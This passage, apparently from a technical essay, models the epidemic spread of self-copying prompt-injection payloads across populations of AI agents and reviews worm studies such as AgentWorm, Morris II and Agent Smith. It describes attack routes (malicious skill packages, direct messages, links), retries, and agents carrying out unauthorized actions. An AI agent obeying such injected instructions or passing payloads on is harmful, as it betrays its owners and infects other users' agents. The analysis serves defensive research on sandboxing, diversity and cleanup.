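Suppose a population has n equally common models. A payload always infects agents on the model where the attacker found it, and it infects agents on any other model with probability t, the transfer rate. One agent in n runs the source model, so the susceptible fraction is

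s = (1 + (n − 1)t) / n.

The effective number of independent models, N, is the number of equally common models with no transfer between them that would give the same susceptible fraction. Models without transfer give s = 1/N, so

N = n / (1 + (n − 1)t) and R = k / N.

With ten models and a transfer rate of 0.2, s is 0.28 and the ten models count as 3.6 independent ones. If each infected agent exposes five others, R is 1.4. Someone who treated all ten models as independent would calculate an R of 0.5 and expect the outbreak to die out.

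| Transfer rate | 5 models count as | 10 models | 20 models | 100 models | Upper limit | Models needed for R below 1 with five exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | None | 6 |
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 10.3 | 16.8 | 20 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5 | Impossible |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Impossible |

The effective number of independent models cannot exceed 1/t, where t is the transfer rate. As the number of models grows, the source model's share shrinks toward zero, but the payload still infects a share t of the rest. At a transfer rate of 0.2, the effective number is at most five, however many models there are.

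If t is at least 1/k, adding models can't bring R below 1. For example, with five exposures and t = 0.2, R is 1 + 4/n, which gets closer to 1 with every new model but never reaches it. The defender then has to reduce exposures or transfer. Halving the transfer rate from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the effective number for ten models from 3.6 to 5.3, while going from ten models to 100 with the rate still at 0.2 raises it only to 4.8.

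Some measured transfer rates are far above 0.2. In the Gray Swan rerun, attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 44% to 81% of tries on the other models. Even at 44%, the effective number of independent models is at most 2.3.

### The same formula in survey sampling

Survey researchers have a similar problem when they interview people who resemble each other. Ten members of one choir tell a researcher less about the public's taste in music than ten strangers do. Leslie Kish gave the standard correction, called the design effect, in 1965. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives it as 1 + ρ(B − 1) for groups of B people, where ρ measures how strongly answers within a group correlate. Dividing the number of people by the design effect gives the number of independent answers they are worth. With ρ = 0.2, the ten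 singers count as 3.6 strangers, the same result as for ten models at t = 0.2.

The formulas match because both are averages over pairs. Ten models form 100 ordered pairs, counting each model's pair with itself. The ten self-pairs have the value 1 and the other 90 have the value t, so the average is (10 + 90t)/100, which is s. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives Kish's formula from the same sum, with correlations instead of transfer rates. The transfer rates don't all have to be equal. If the models are equally common, using the mean of the 90 rates as t gives the correct average susceptible fraction, although a payload from one particular model can do better or worse.

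A transfer rate is different from a correlation. Suppose 10% of payloads work on each of two models, and success on one is unrelated to success on the other. The correlation is zero, but the transfer rate is 0.1, because a payload that works on the first model has a 10% chance of working on the second. In general, if a share p of payloads works on each model and the correlation is φ, the transfer rate is t = p + φ(1 − p). The two are close when p is small, but the transfer rate is higher when p is large, so using the correlation in the formula for the effective number of models makes a mix of models look safer than it is.

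### Lineages

A lineage is a base model and the models developers derive from it by fine-tuning, merging or distillation. Tan and colleagues found that jailbreaks transfer much better within a lineage than between lineages, so using one transfer rate for all pairs of models can be misleading.

Take 20 equally common models in four lineages of five, with a transfer rate of 0.6 within a lineage and 0.15 between lineages. A payload found on one model infects all agents on that model, 60% of those on its four relatives and 15% of those on the 15 unrelated models:

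s = (1 + 4 × 0.6 + 15 × 0.15) / 20 = 0.28.

The 20 models therefore count as 3.5 independent models. With five exposures, R is 1.4, compared with 0.25 if all 20 were independent. In this example, the number of lineages, four, is a much better estimate of the effective number than the number of models.

Adding more models to existing lineages barely raises the effective number. Doubling every lineage to ten models raises it from 3.5 to 3.7, and even an unlimited number of relatives would raise it only to 3.8. Adding one new lineage of five models instead raises it to 3.9. A buyer who wants diversity should therefore look for a different base model before looking for a different vendor.

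Adding new lineages also raises the effective number only up to a limit, because some attacks still transfer between lineages. In this example, that limit is 6.7 (1/0.15), and it takes 11 lineages to bring R below 1 with five exposures.

### Unequal shares

Models are rarely equally common. Suppose four model families have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the agents, and attacks don't transfer between families. The chance that two randomly picked agents run models from the same family is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30. This is also the average fraction of agents susceptible to a payload, if the chance that the attacker finds it on a given family equals that family's share. The effective number of independent models is therefore 1/0.30, or about 3.3. Ecologists use the same measure for species and call it the inverse Simpson index.

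With a transfer rate of 0.2, a payload also infects a fifth of the agents in other families. The average susceptible fraction is 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.44, and the four families count as 2.3 independent models.

Ecologists have generalized the index in the same way, because a meadow with ten species of grass is less diverse than one with ten very different plants. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (Leinster and Meckes, 2015) describes a set of measures, introduced by Leinster and Cobbold, that combine how common each species is with how similar it is to the others. When similarity is based on the species' family tree, *How to partition diversity* (2014) calls the result an "effective number of distinct lineages". With transfer rates as the similarities, one of these measures gives exactly the 2.3 above.

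The measures differ in how much weight they give to rare species. At one extreme, only the species with the most individuals similar to it counts. For AI models, this corresponds to an attacker who chooses the source model from which the payload reaches the most agents. If the attacker targets the largest family, the payload infects 40% of agents directly and a fifth of the other 60%, or 52% in total. The table compares this with other payloads.

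| Payload | Susceptible fraction | Families count as | R with two exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found on the smallest family | 28% | 3.6 | 0.56 |
| Average over families, weighted by share | 44% | 2.3 | 0.88 |
| Rewritten by each host | 47% | 2.1 | 0.93 |
| Found on the largest family | 52% | 1.9 | 1.04 |

With two exposures, the average payload dies out, but a payload aimed at the largest family is just above the threshold. The figure for the rewritten payload comes from the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, and it is above the average because infections build up in the larger families.

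Attacks that work on resistant models tend to transfer well, so a payload found on a rare but resistant model can infect more agents than one found on the largest family. If payloads from the family with 10% of agents worked on 60% of agents in the other families, they would infect 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 64% of all agents.

### Choosing the best mix

An equal split isn't the best choice when some models are related. Suppose a company can use two fine-tuned versions of one base model, with a transfer rate of 0.6 between them, and a third model with no transfer to or from either. If each runs a third of the agents, a payload from one of the related models infects 53% of all agents. If the unrelated model runs 44% and each related model runs 28%, a payload from any model infects 44%. With two exposures, this lowers the worst R from 1.07 to 0.89.

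Leinster and Cobbold's measures lead to the same advice for a pond with two similar frog species and one newt species, where diversity is greatest if newts make up more than a third of the animals. Leinster and Meckes prove that one mix is best by every measure in the set, however much weight it gives to rare species. For AI models, this means the mix with the lowest average susceptible fraction also does best against an attacker who picks the source model. The best mix may leave out some models.

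The proof requires transfer to be equal in both directions, but measured transfer is often unequal. A company with a full transfer matrix should therefore calculate R directly for each possible mix.

### A concentrated sample

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 academic designs for AI agents that trade on financial markets. Twelve of the papers reported using a model from the GPT-4 family, and ten of those used plain GPT-4. The other three designs each used a different model.

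If the GPT-4 family counts as one model and attacks on it do not transfer to the others, the 15 designs count as 1.5 independent models. A transfer rate of 0.2 lowers this to 1.4. At that rate, a payload found on the GPT-4 family would infect 84% of agents if every design had the same number of agents.

This is a small sample from a specialized field, and it describes papers rather than running systems. Wang and Saxena found that four of the seven designs with public code now support newer models from several companies. The most popular one, TradingAgents, uses GPT-6 Sol by default. The shift to newer models may add diversity, but a default can reduce diversity because many users will never change the setting. TradingAgents has more than 100,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, so its default probably matters more than the choices in several less popular designs combined.

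Only the mix of models among agents that exchange messages matters, so a company doesn't need market shares for the whole industry. It can estimate that mix from its own message logs by counting how many exposures each model would receive.

Wang and Saxena also ran a simulated market that shows how the effective number can depend on the input. They measured how three models from different companies trade, then created agents that make decisions the same way. With 200 agents modeled on DeepSeek V4 Flash, one fake headline crashed the market in 93% of runs. Using a mix of all three models only reduced this to 92%, because all three tend to sell on such news.

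Diversity helped more when prices fell for another reason. A crash that would have been 9.2% without AI agents became 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents but only 12.8% with the mix, since one of the three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, doesn't sell just because prices are falling. No agent infected another in these simulations, but the results show that the same three models can act almost like one model in response to one input and more independently in response to another.

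### Correlated errors as a substitute for transfer rates

Data on ordinary mistakes exist for hundreds of models and could serve as an imperfect substitute where nobody has measured transfer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

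The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a transfer rate. If the second model errs on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, it repeats only 30% of the first model's wrong answers.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied Kish's formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of models could be worth more than 2.6. The first five models provided 2.0 votes on average, and the other four added 0.2.

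Other tasks give similar results. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations. Wang and Saxena cite a study of a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

Kohli's figure would be even lower if the errors were infections. The models were wrong about 32% of the time, so a correlation of 0.39 corresponds to a transfer rate of 0.32 + 0.39 × 0.68 = 0.59. At that rate, nine models count as 1.6 independent models. A vote still gains something from a second model that often makes the same mistakes, but a payload that works on both models infects more agents.

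These studies make it hard to assume that models from different companies are independent. They are much less useful for estimating how many independent models a particular mix is equivalent to, because shared errors don't follow lineages closely. Kim and colleagues found that having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard but by only 2 on the Stanford one. Accuracy mattered more on the Stanford leaderboard, where two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more.

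*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found no clear effect of model family on how similar their errors were. The models' average errors on each question correlated at about 0.65 once the influence of extreme values was reduced. Some of this correlation may come from the questions, since a misleading question can cause the same mistake in unrelated models. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, by contrast, a shared parent made a large difference to how well optimized jailbreaks transferred. A defender who relied on correlated errors could therefore miss the pairs of models between which such attacks transfer best.

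*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) introduces a measure of how similar models are that corrects for their accuracy. Without this correction, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time look very similar, because they are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions by chance. The measure is 0 for models that agree no more than chance predicts and rises as they make more of the same mistakes. The paper found that leading models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

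In the competition data, a model's capability is only weakly linked to how easily attackers hijack it, so there is little reason to assume that attacks follow the same trend. If they did, diversity would protect less with each generation. A similarity score is also the same in both directions, so it cannot reflect that attacks often transfer well from one model to another but badly the other way.

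Correlated errors are most useful for finding pairs of models to test. Kim and colleagues noticed that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A defender who sees such a figure should treat the two models as one until a transfer test shows otherwise.

A defender without a transfer matrix can also work backward from the threshold. In the example with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% and two exposures, a payload found on the largest family can spread if its transfer rate to the others exceeds 0.17, so the defender only has to find out whether the rate is above or below that value. If five of 100 payloads found on the largest family work on the others, the average rate is probably below 0.11, which is low enough. The defender would still have to check whether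 any single payload transfers much better than average.

### Can one provider protect everyone at once?

A monoculture may have an advantage that the effective number doesn't measure. If every agent uses the same hosted model, its provider can block a payload for all of them at once, whereas with a mix of models, several providers would each have to block it.

Cleaning time affects R through the number of exposures. If infected agents expose a fixed number of others each day, then

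R = exposures per day × days until cleaned / N.

| Population | Effective number | Days until cleaned | R with two exposures a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monoculture | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Mix, cleaned slowly | 2.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Mix, cleaned as fast as the monoculture | 2.5 | 1 | 0.8 |

The objection is therefore correct in principle. A mix that counts as 2.5 models has a lower R than the monoculture only if cleaning takes less than 2.5 times as long. But fast cleaning doesn't make the monoculture safe in this example. Bringing its R below 1 would require cleaning each agent within half a day, compared with a day and a quarter for the mix.

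This calculation assumes that each agent is cleaned a fixed time after its infection. A central patch instead reaches every agent on the same date, and the outbreak grows until then. Without any earlier cleaning, the number of infected agents triples every day in the monoculture and grows by 80% a day in the mix. One infection becomes 243 after five days in the monoculture, while in the mix it becomes 19 after five days and 357 after ten. The monoculture's patch therefore has to arrive in just over half the time to keep the outbreak to the same size.

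In a mix of models, an outbreak can also end before every provider has blocked the payload. In the example with four unequal families, a payload found on the largest one has an R of 2.6 with five exposures. If that family's provider blocks it, the payload can infect only a fifth of the remaining 60% of agents, or 12% of the total. R falls to 0.6 and the outbreak dies out, even if the other three providers do nothing.

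Patching may also work less well against payloads than it did against Code Red. Wang and Saxena argue that no patch can remove the vulnerability, because an agent has to follow instructions to be useful. They cite a test in which attackers adapted their methods to 12 published defenses, and most defenses failed more than 90% of the time. A provider may still be able to block a particular payload quickly, but the attacker can release a modified version, and the provider has to start again.

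Central patching is also available only for hosted models. Each company that downloads and fine-tunes an open model has to update its own copies. These copies can share weaknesses like a monoculture but be cleaned as slowly as a mix of different models. Even with a hosted model, operators may have to remove the payload from their agents' memories and files themselves, and many may not be prepared to act quickly. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of US banks had no kill switch for their AI models or no procedure for reporting failures.

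A stronger argument for a monoculture is that everyone could use the most resistant model. In a prompt injection test that Wang and Saxena cite, attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6, 27.2% on GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If these were infection rates, a population that used only Opus would have s = 0.107 and count as more than nine fully vulnerable models. An equal mix of the three would have an average s of 0.225 and count as 4.4, so adding the two weaker models would roughly double R.

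However, these rates are averages over many attacks, and an attacker can choose a payload that works on Opus every time. In a population that uses only Opus, that payload infects every agent it reaches. If its transfer rate to the other two models were 0.6, about the middle of the range measured for attacks on the older Opus 4.5, it would infect 73% of the mixed population, and the mix would count as 1.4 models against it.

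## A worked example with five models and one self-replicating attack

In *AgentWorm* (March 2026), Zhang and colleagues tested the same self-copying attack on five models. They counted a trial as a success only if the payload completed all three stages of infection, so their success rates, unlike jailbreak rates, can serve directly as estimates of the susceptible fraction.

### The experiment

The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework (software that gives a model memory, tools and access to messages). OpenClaw agents can run commands on their owner's computer and edit their own settings. Zhang and colleagues ran several copies on one machine in a private network. The copies shared no files and could reach each other only through a relay that imitated services such as Telegram and WhatsApp.

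The payload reached its target by one of three routes: a link to a web page, a skill package (an add-on that gives an agent a new ability) or a direct message. It was designed to perform one of three harmful actions: collecting information about the computer, wasting its resources or fetching further commands from the attacker. Five models, three routes and three actions make 45 combinations, and the researchers ran 50 trials of each, or 2,250 in total.

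The researchers infected the first agent themselves and did not intervene again. The infected agent had up to three attempts to infect its target, each a conversation of up to eight turns. A trial succeeded if the target saved the payload, carried out the harmful action after a restart and included the payload in its next reply to an ordinary message. The researchers checked the first two stages by inspecting the computer's files, which is more reliable than asking another model whether an attack worked.

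The last column of the table assumes, as Zhang and colleagues do, that each infected agent contacts five others per cycle of interaction.

| Model | Skill package | Direct message | All three routes | New infections per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 3.9 |
| GLM-5 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| Nemotron-3 | about 0.87 | about 0.38 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
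| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| Equal mix | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 3.14 |

The two approximate figures for Nemotron-3 follow from the averages in the bottom row. Each model's overall rate comes from 450 trials, so its margin of error is at most about five percentage points.

These rates leave out carriers, which skip the harmful action but still spread the payload. Kimi often saved the payload but then blocked the harmful command. It completed all three stages in 40% of trials but passed the payload on in 55%. Including carriers raises new infections per cycle from 2.0 to 2.75 for Kimi and from 4.2 to 4.75 for MiniMax. The rest of the calculation uses the stricter rates, so it somewhat understates how fast the attack would spread under these conditions.

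### A mixed population and a resistant monoculture

An equal mix of the five models produces 3.14 new infections per cycle, fewer than MiniMax alone but clearly more than Kimi alone. The effective number of independent models is 1.6 for the five-model mix and 2.5 for a population that runs only Kimi.

The susceptible fraction of a mix is an average, so it can't be lower than that of its most resistant member. Diversity worked in earlier examples because the payload failed completely on some families, which put zeros into the average. This payload worked at least some of the time on all five models. If it had instead worked on MiniMax 84% of the time and never on the other four, the equal mix would have had a susceptible fraction of 0.17 and only 0.84 new infections per cycle.

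Zhang and colleagues report one rate for each model rather than one for each pair of sender and target, so this comparison assumes that the sender's model doesn't affect the rate. That assumption is reasonable for links and skill packages but less so for direct messages, which each infected agent rewrites.

An attacker would also choose the route and harmful action deliberately. Kimi was most vulnerable to a skill package that collected information, which infected it 74% of the time. The same package infected MiniMax, DeepSeek and GLM 92% of the time each. Against that payload, a Kimi monoculture has 3.7 new infections per cycle and an equal mix of these four models has 4.4. Kimi alone is still the better choice, but its advantage is much smaller than under the overall rates.

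The researchers used the same fixed templates on every model. They didn't search for a payload that works especially well on Kimi, as an attacker facing a Kimi monoculture would. So the results support choosing a resistant model over a mix against this attack, but they don't show which population does better against an attacker who adapts.

### When agents share a framework

The route of attack affected infection rates about as much as the choice of model did. Skill packages infected 82% of targets on average, and direct messages infected 55%. For GLM, the gap between the two routes (90% and 39%) was larger than the overall gap between the most and least susceptible models (84% and 40%). Against skill packages, the five models are equivalent to only 1.2 independent models.

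The likely reason is that all five models ran on OpenClaw, which presents a skill package to the model as part of the agent's own equipment. A model that rejects instructions in a stranger's message may still follow them in a tool it already has. The 82% may still be too high for a real outbreak, because the researchers installed the packages in advance. If only half of the agents that received a recommendation installed the package, the susceptible fraction would be 0.41, which is lower than the fraction for direct messages.

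OpenClaw is similarly vulnerable when it runs models from other companies. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) connected it to real email, payment and file systems and tested 12 harmful outcomes, such as an unauthorized refund. Without tampering, the agents carried out the harmful request in 10% to 37% of cases. With a malicious skill installed, they did so in 55% of cases with Claude Opus 4.6, 58% with GPT-5.4, 72% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of the explanation is that a skill can contain code that runs on the computer without the model inspecting it, and a more careful model doesn't protect against that code.

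*Skill-Inject* (2026) measured a related weakness across several models and frameworks by hiding legitimate-looking instructions in skill files. Agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 followed them 41% of the time, agents running Gemini 3 Flash followed them 79% of the time, and most other models were above 50%. Neither study tested whether the agents would pass anything on, so the rates cover only the first two stages of infection.

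The same model can also behave very differently in two frameworks. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested Kimi-K2.5 in OpenClaw and in KimiClaw, a hosted service that Kimi's developer built on OpenClaw. Attempts to use the agent to move from one computer to others on the network succeeded 8% of the time in OpenClaw and 67% of the time in KimiClaw. These percentages probably represent one and eight successes in 12 tests each, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper attributes it to KimiClaw's deeper use of tools and looser controls.

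They also tested versions of OpenClaw from Tencent, Zhipu, MiniMax and Volcano Engine. These products come from separate companies and in many cases use separate models, but they all descend from one framework. A flaw in the way OpenClaw loads skills could affect every version in which the company hasn't changed that part. Because agents can be related through their frameworks as well as their models, an estimate should treat each combination of model and framework as one unit. Two agents should count as independent only if they differ in both and a test supports it.

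Zhang and colleagues repeated their attack on Hermes Agent, a separate framework built by Nous Research. They conclude that the weakness comes from how autonomous agents are generally built, because they have lasting memory and broad permissions and do not firmly separate their owner's instructions from a stranger's. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) supports this conclusion with attacks that spread over several steps in three other open-source frameworks, which it does not name.

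Both results show that each framework can be infected. For an outbreak to spread through a population with several frameworks, the same payload must also work on all of them without anyone adapting it. A payload written for one framework could fail on another simply because they store their settings in different places and offer different tools. A transfer matrix with frameworks as rows and columns would measure how well payloads transfer between them.

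### Three attempts at the same target

The retries test whether susceptibility is all-or-nothing or leaky. The infection rate after three attempts would equal the rate after one, p, if susceptibility were all-or-nothing, but would rise to 1 − (1 − p)³ if it were leaky and the attempts were independent.

| Model | First attempt | Up to three attempts, observed | Independent attempts | Independent attempts, corrected for stopping early |
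|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| GLM-5 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

The observed rates lie between the two predictions. This could be because all four models are partly all-or-nothing, but it could also be because the infected agent tried again only if its target hadn't saved the payload. A target that saved the payload and then blocked the harmful action counted as a failure and was not attacked again. Kimi, for example, saved the payload in 65% of trials, so many of its failures came after it had saved the payload.

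The last column corrects for this by applying the three attempts only to the saving stage and assuming that the later stages succeed equally often whichever attempt worked. For MiniMax, DeepSeek and Kimi, the corrected prediction is within five percentage points of the observed rate, so their behavior is close to leaky. Only GLM remains far off, at 0.56 instead of 0.79.

Part of GLM's gap arises because the table pools nine conditions for each model. GLM was far more susceptible to skill packages than to the other two routes, so many skill-package trials would have succeeded on the first attempt. That raises the overall first-attempt rate and leaves mostly difficult cases for the retries. But pooling can't explain the whole gap. Even if every successful skill-package trial had succeeded on the first attempt, independent attempts on the other two routes would give an overall first-attempt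 rate of only about 0.40, below the observed 0.48.

GLM may therefore make more consistent decisions than the other models. The retries may also have been weaker than the first attempt, since the infected agent reworded its approach each time. Sending the same message to many fresh GLM agents would distinguish between these explanations.

The spread calculation allows up to three attempts per contact. With only one, new infections per cycle would fall from 4.2 to 3.1 for MiniMax and from 2.0 to 1.1 for Kimi. Limiting how often one agent can approach another would therefore slow the attack considerably, especially among agents that usually refuse the first time.

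### Longer chains

Zhang and colleagues also followed the payload along chains of up to five further agents, testing ten chains for each combination of route and harmful action. They ran their additional tests on MiniMax unless they stated otherwise.

| Route | Average length of chain | Success rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| Skill package | 4.8 | 96% |
| Web link | 4.1 | 86% |
| Direct message | 3.0 | 74% |

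Links and skill packages kept the original text, but each agent rewrote the direct messages, so the instructions became vaguer and an order from a coordinator turned into a suggestion from a colleague. In the single-step trials, direct messages were the most effective route against MiniMax, with a 96% success rate, but over longer chains they were the least effective.

With five contacts per cycle, a drop from 96% to 74% lowers new infections from 4.8 to 3.7 per cycle. The decay slows the outbreak but comes nowhere near stopping it, at least over five steps. The payload could still die out later if the text kept degrading. Five steps are too few to tell, because at 3.7 new infections per cycle, an outbreak starting with one agent would need about seven cycles to reach 40,000.

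Infected agents also didn't recover on their own. In 90 further trials, the researchers restarted each infected agent five times, and the payload was still there every time. The harmful action ran again after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route.

### From growth per cycle to the epidemic threshold

Zhang and colleagues project these results onto a population of 40,000 OpenClaw agents. Each infected agent contacts five random others per cycle. Operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, but cleaned agents can be infected again. In the projection, an outbreak among MiniMax agents approaches its maximum within seven or eight cycles, and one among Kimi agents levels off with about 95% of agents infected.

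The paper uses R0, the usual symbol for a reproduction number, for new infections per cycle, which is 2.0 for Kimi and 4.2 for MiniMax. It states that any value above 1 guarantees an outbreak. But a reproduction number counts all the infections an agent causes before somebody cleans it, and with a 5% chance of cleaning per cycle, an agent stays infected for 20 cycles on average. Multiplying by 20 gives R = 40 for Kimi and 84 for MiniMax. The paper also calculates a proper threshold value, which ranges from 21 to 32 and is lower because the calculation converts cycles into continuous time.

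On the paper's equations, the number of infected agents changes in each cycle by a factor of

(1 + ks)(1 − γ),

where k is the number of contacts per cycle, s the susceptible fraction and γ the share of infected agents that operators clean per cycle. The outbreak grows if this factor is above 1. With Kimi, 100 infected agents infect 200 others, which makes 300. Operators would have to clean 200 of the 300, or 67%, just to get back to 100. With MiniMax, they would have to clean 420 of 520, or 81%.

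The label can therefore mislead in both directions. With one contact per cycle instead of five and 5% cleaning, the equal mix has 0.63 new infections per cycle, but the outbreak still grows by 55% each cycle. With five contacts and 70% cleaning, Kimi has 2.0 new infections per cycle, but the outbreak shrinks.

Zhang and colleagues also tried cleaning 50% of infected agents per cycle and found that 37% to 58% of agents would still be infected in the long run. Their equations imply that cleaning alone can prevent a widespread outbreak if the rate exceeds 67% to 81% per cycle, although they conclude that it cannot. Whether this is feasible depends on the length of a cycle. A well-organized company might be able to find and clean two-thirds of all infected agents within a week, but doing so within an hour would require automation.

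The threshold also depends on how soon operators can clean an infected agent. The equations assume they can do so in the same cycle it becomes infected. If operators could clean only agents infected in earlier cycles, the outbreak would continue even if they cleaned every such agent each cycle, because each would already have infected at least two others.

At the paper's standard cleaning rate of 5%, the outbreak dies out only if the susceptible fraction is below about 1%. Zhang and colleagues expect lower rates in practice than in the laboratory, because real agents read many other messages, some owners change the default settings and people may notice a strange request. But Kimi's rate would have to be almost 40 times lower before the projected outbreak died out.

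The outbreak's projected size is less certain than its growth. The 95% level for Kimi holds only if every agent can eventually be infected, which is the leaky case. If 60% of Kimi agents always resisted, the outbreak would start at the same speed but settle at about 38% of the population. Kimi's retries fit the leaky case better, but those trials used identical agents with default settings. Real agents differ in their settings and permissions, and some would resist every time.

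### Sandboxes and other defenses

OpenClaw includes a sandbox, which prevents an agent from making lasting changes to its own settings. When Zhang and colleagues switched it on, the attack's success rate fell to zero. Another built-in control restricts which commands an agent can run. It suppressed the harmful actions but not the copying, so infected agents could still spread the attack.

Operators seem to use neither the sandbox nor the command restrictions. Nobody had enabled either in the publicly available OpenClaw configurations that the researchers examined. People who publish their configurations may not be typical, but bug reports suggest why others would also leave them off. One operator gave up on a related control, which asks for approval before commands run, because it took 20 to 30 minutes a day.

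A sandboxed agent is immune, so the herd immunity calculation applies. In the equal mix, with 5% cleaning per cycle, about 98% of agents would need a sandbox to bring the susceptible fraction down to the 1% threshold. With 50% cleaning, the threshold rises to 20%, and sandboxing 68% of agents would be enough. If operators combine faster cleaning with sandboxing, neither has to be nearly perfect. Because few operators change a default, Zhang and colleagues recommend that OpenClaw ship with the sandbox on.

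Weaker protection may not stop the outbreak. *Your Agent, Their Asset* reports an experiment in which agents were told to wait for their owner's approval before changing their memory or settings. They accepted 5% of malicious changes, down from 87%, but also rejected most legitimate ones. If the susceptible fraction in the projection were 5%, the outbreak would still grow by about 19% per cycle with five contacts and 5% cleaning.

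### Five random contacts

The projection assumes that each infected agent makes five new contacts in every cycle and that these contacts are random. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offers some evidence on both assumptions. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found an average of 4.2 connections per agent in its sample. This is close to five, but it counts all of an agent's connections in the data, not new contacts per cycle.

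The distinction has a large effect on R. An infected agent in the projection makes 100 contacts over 20 cycles, but if it always talks to the same five agents, it can infect at most five, or four if one of them infected it. If 60% of Kimi agents always resisted, Kimi's R would then be 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, compared with 40 in the simple multiplication above. The equal mix would have an R of about 2.5. Both are above the threshold, but not by much. If the infected agent had only one attempt at each of the four agents, Kimi's R would be 4 × 0.22 = 0.88, and the outbreak would die out.

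Some agents also have far more contacts than others. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that agents replied to 11.7 others on average, but the median was one, because a small number of agents wrote a disproportionate share of the replies. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found the same pattern.

On such a network, many infected agents would infect no others. A Kimi agent that replies to only one other Kimi agent has a 60% chance of infecting nobody, while one that replies to 200 would infect about 80. The outcome would depend heavily on whether the payload reached one of the busy agents early. Operators could therefore prevent more infections by sandboxing the busy agents first than by protecting the same number of agents at random.

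## Comparing the calculation with other cases of spread between agents

Zhang and colleagues counted infections between pairs of agents and along short chains, then extrapolated from those counts to a large population. Other researchers have studied how attacks, errors and unsafe plans move through groups of agents. Their results can be used to check parts of the calculation: how many agents are exposed, how many become infected, how many pass the payload on, and how quickly they recover.

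### The first self-copying payloads

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues built Morris II, a worm that targeted email assistants and was named after the 1988 Internet worm. An assistant that answered an infected email could copy the payload into its reply, and the recipient's assistant would then store it. Cohen and colleagues tested the worm with three models (Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA) and measured how well it copied itself, spread and carried out its harmful action. Because they tested the models separately, the results don't show whether a payload can pass between assistants that run on different models.

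*Prompt Infection*, by Lee and Tiwari (2024), used text payloads on agents running GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, both from OpenAI. In a simulated town of a few dozen agents that met in random pairs, infections followed a logistic curve, growing quickly and then leveling off. Staniford and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to Code Red. Almost any outbreak without recovery produces this curve, because infected agents increasingly meet others that already have the payload. The curve is good evidence of onward spread but can't show how well a payload transfers between models.

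### Agent Smith's epidemic in a single-model population

The largest simulated outbreak is in *Agent Smith*, by Gu and colleagues (2024), with up to one million agents running LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads text and images. The attacker places one image in one agent's memory. In every round, the agents form random pairs. One agent in each pair picks an image from the album in its memory and asks the other about it, and the other agent then adds the image to its own album. The attacker optimizes the image so that agents pick it repeatedly.

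Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, describe the spread in this setting with one equation. If p is the infected share of agents, the share in the next round is

p + ½βp(1 − p) − γp,

where β is the probability that a clean agent becomes infected when an infected one shows it an image, and γ is the share of infected agents that recover in each round. The ½ is there because an infected agent asks the question in only half of its conversations on average, and the image doesn't travel in the other direction.

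The equation is a special case of R = k × s. On average, an agent stays infected for 1/γ rounds and exposes half an agent per round, so k = 1/(2γ). The susceptible fraction is β, which gives R = β/(2γ). The condition Ma and colleagues derive for an outbreak to grow, β > 2γ, is therefore the same as R > 1.

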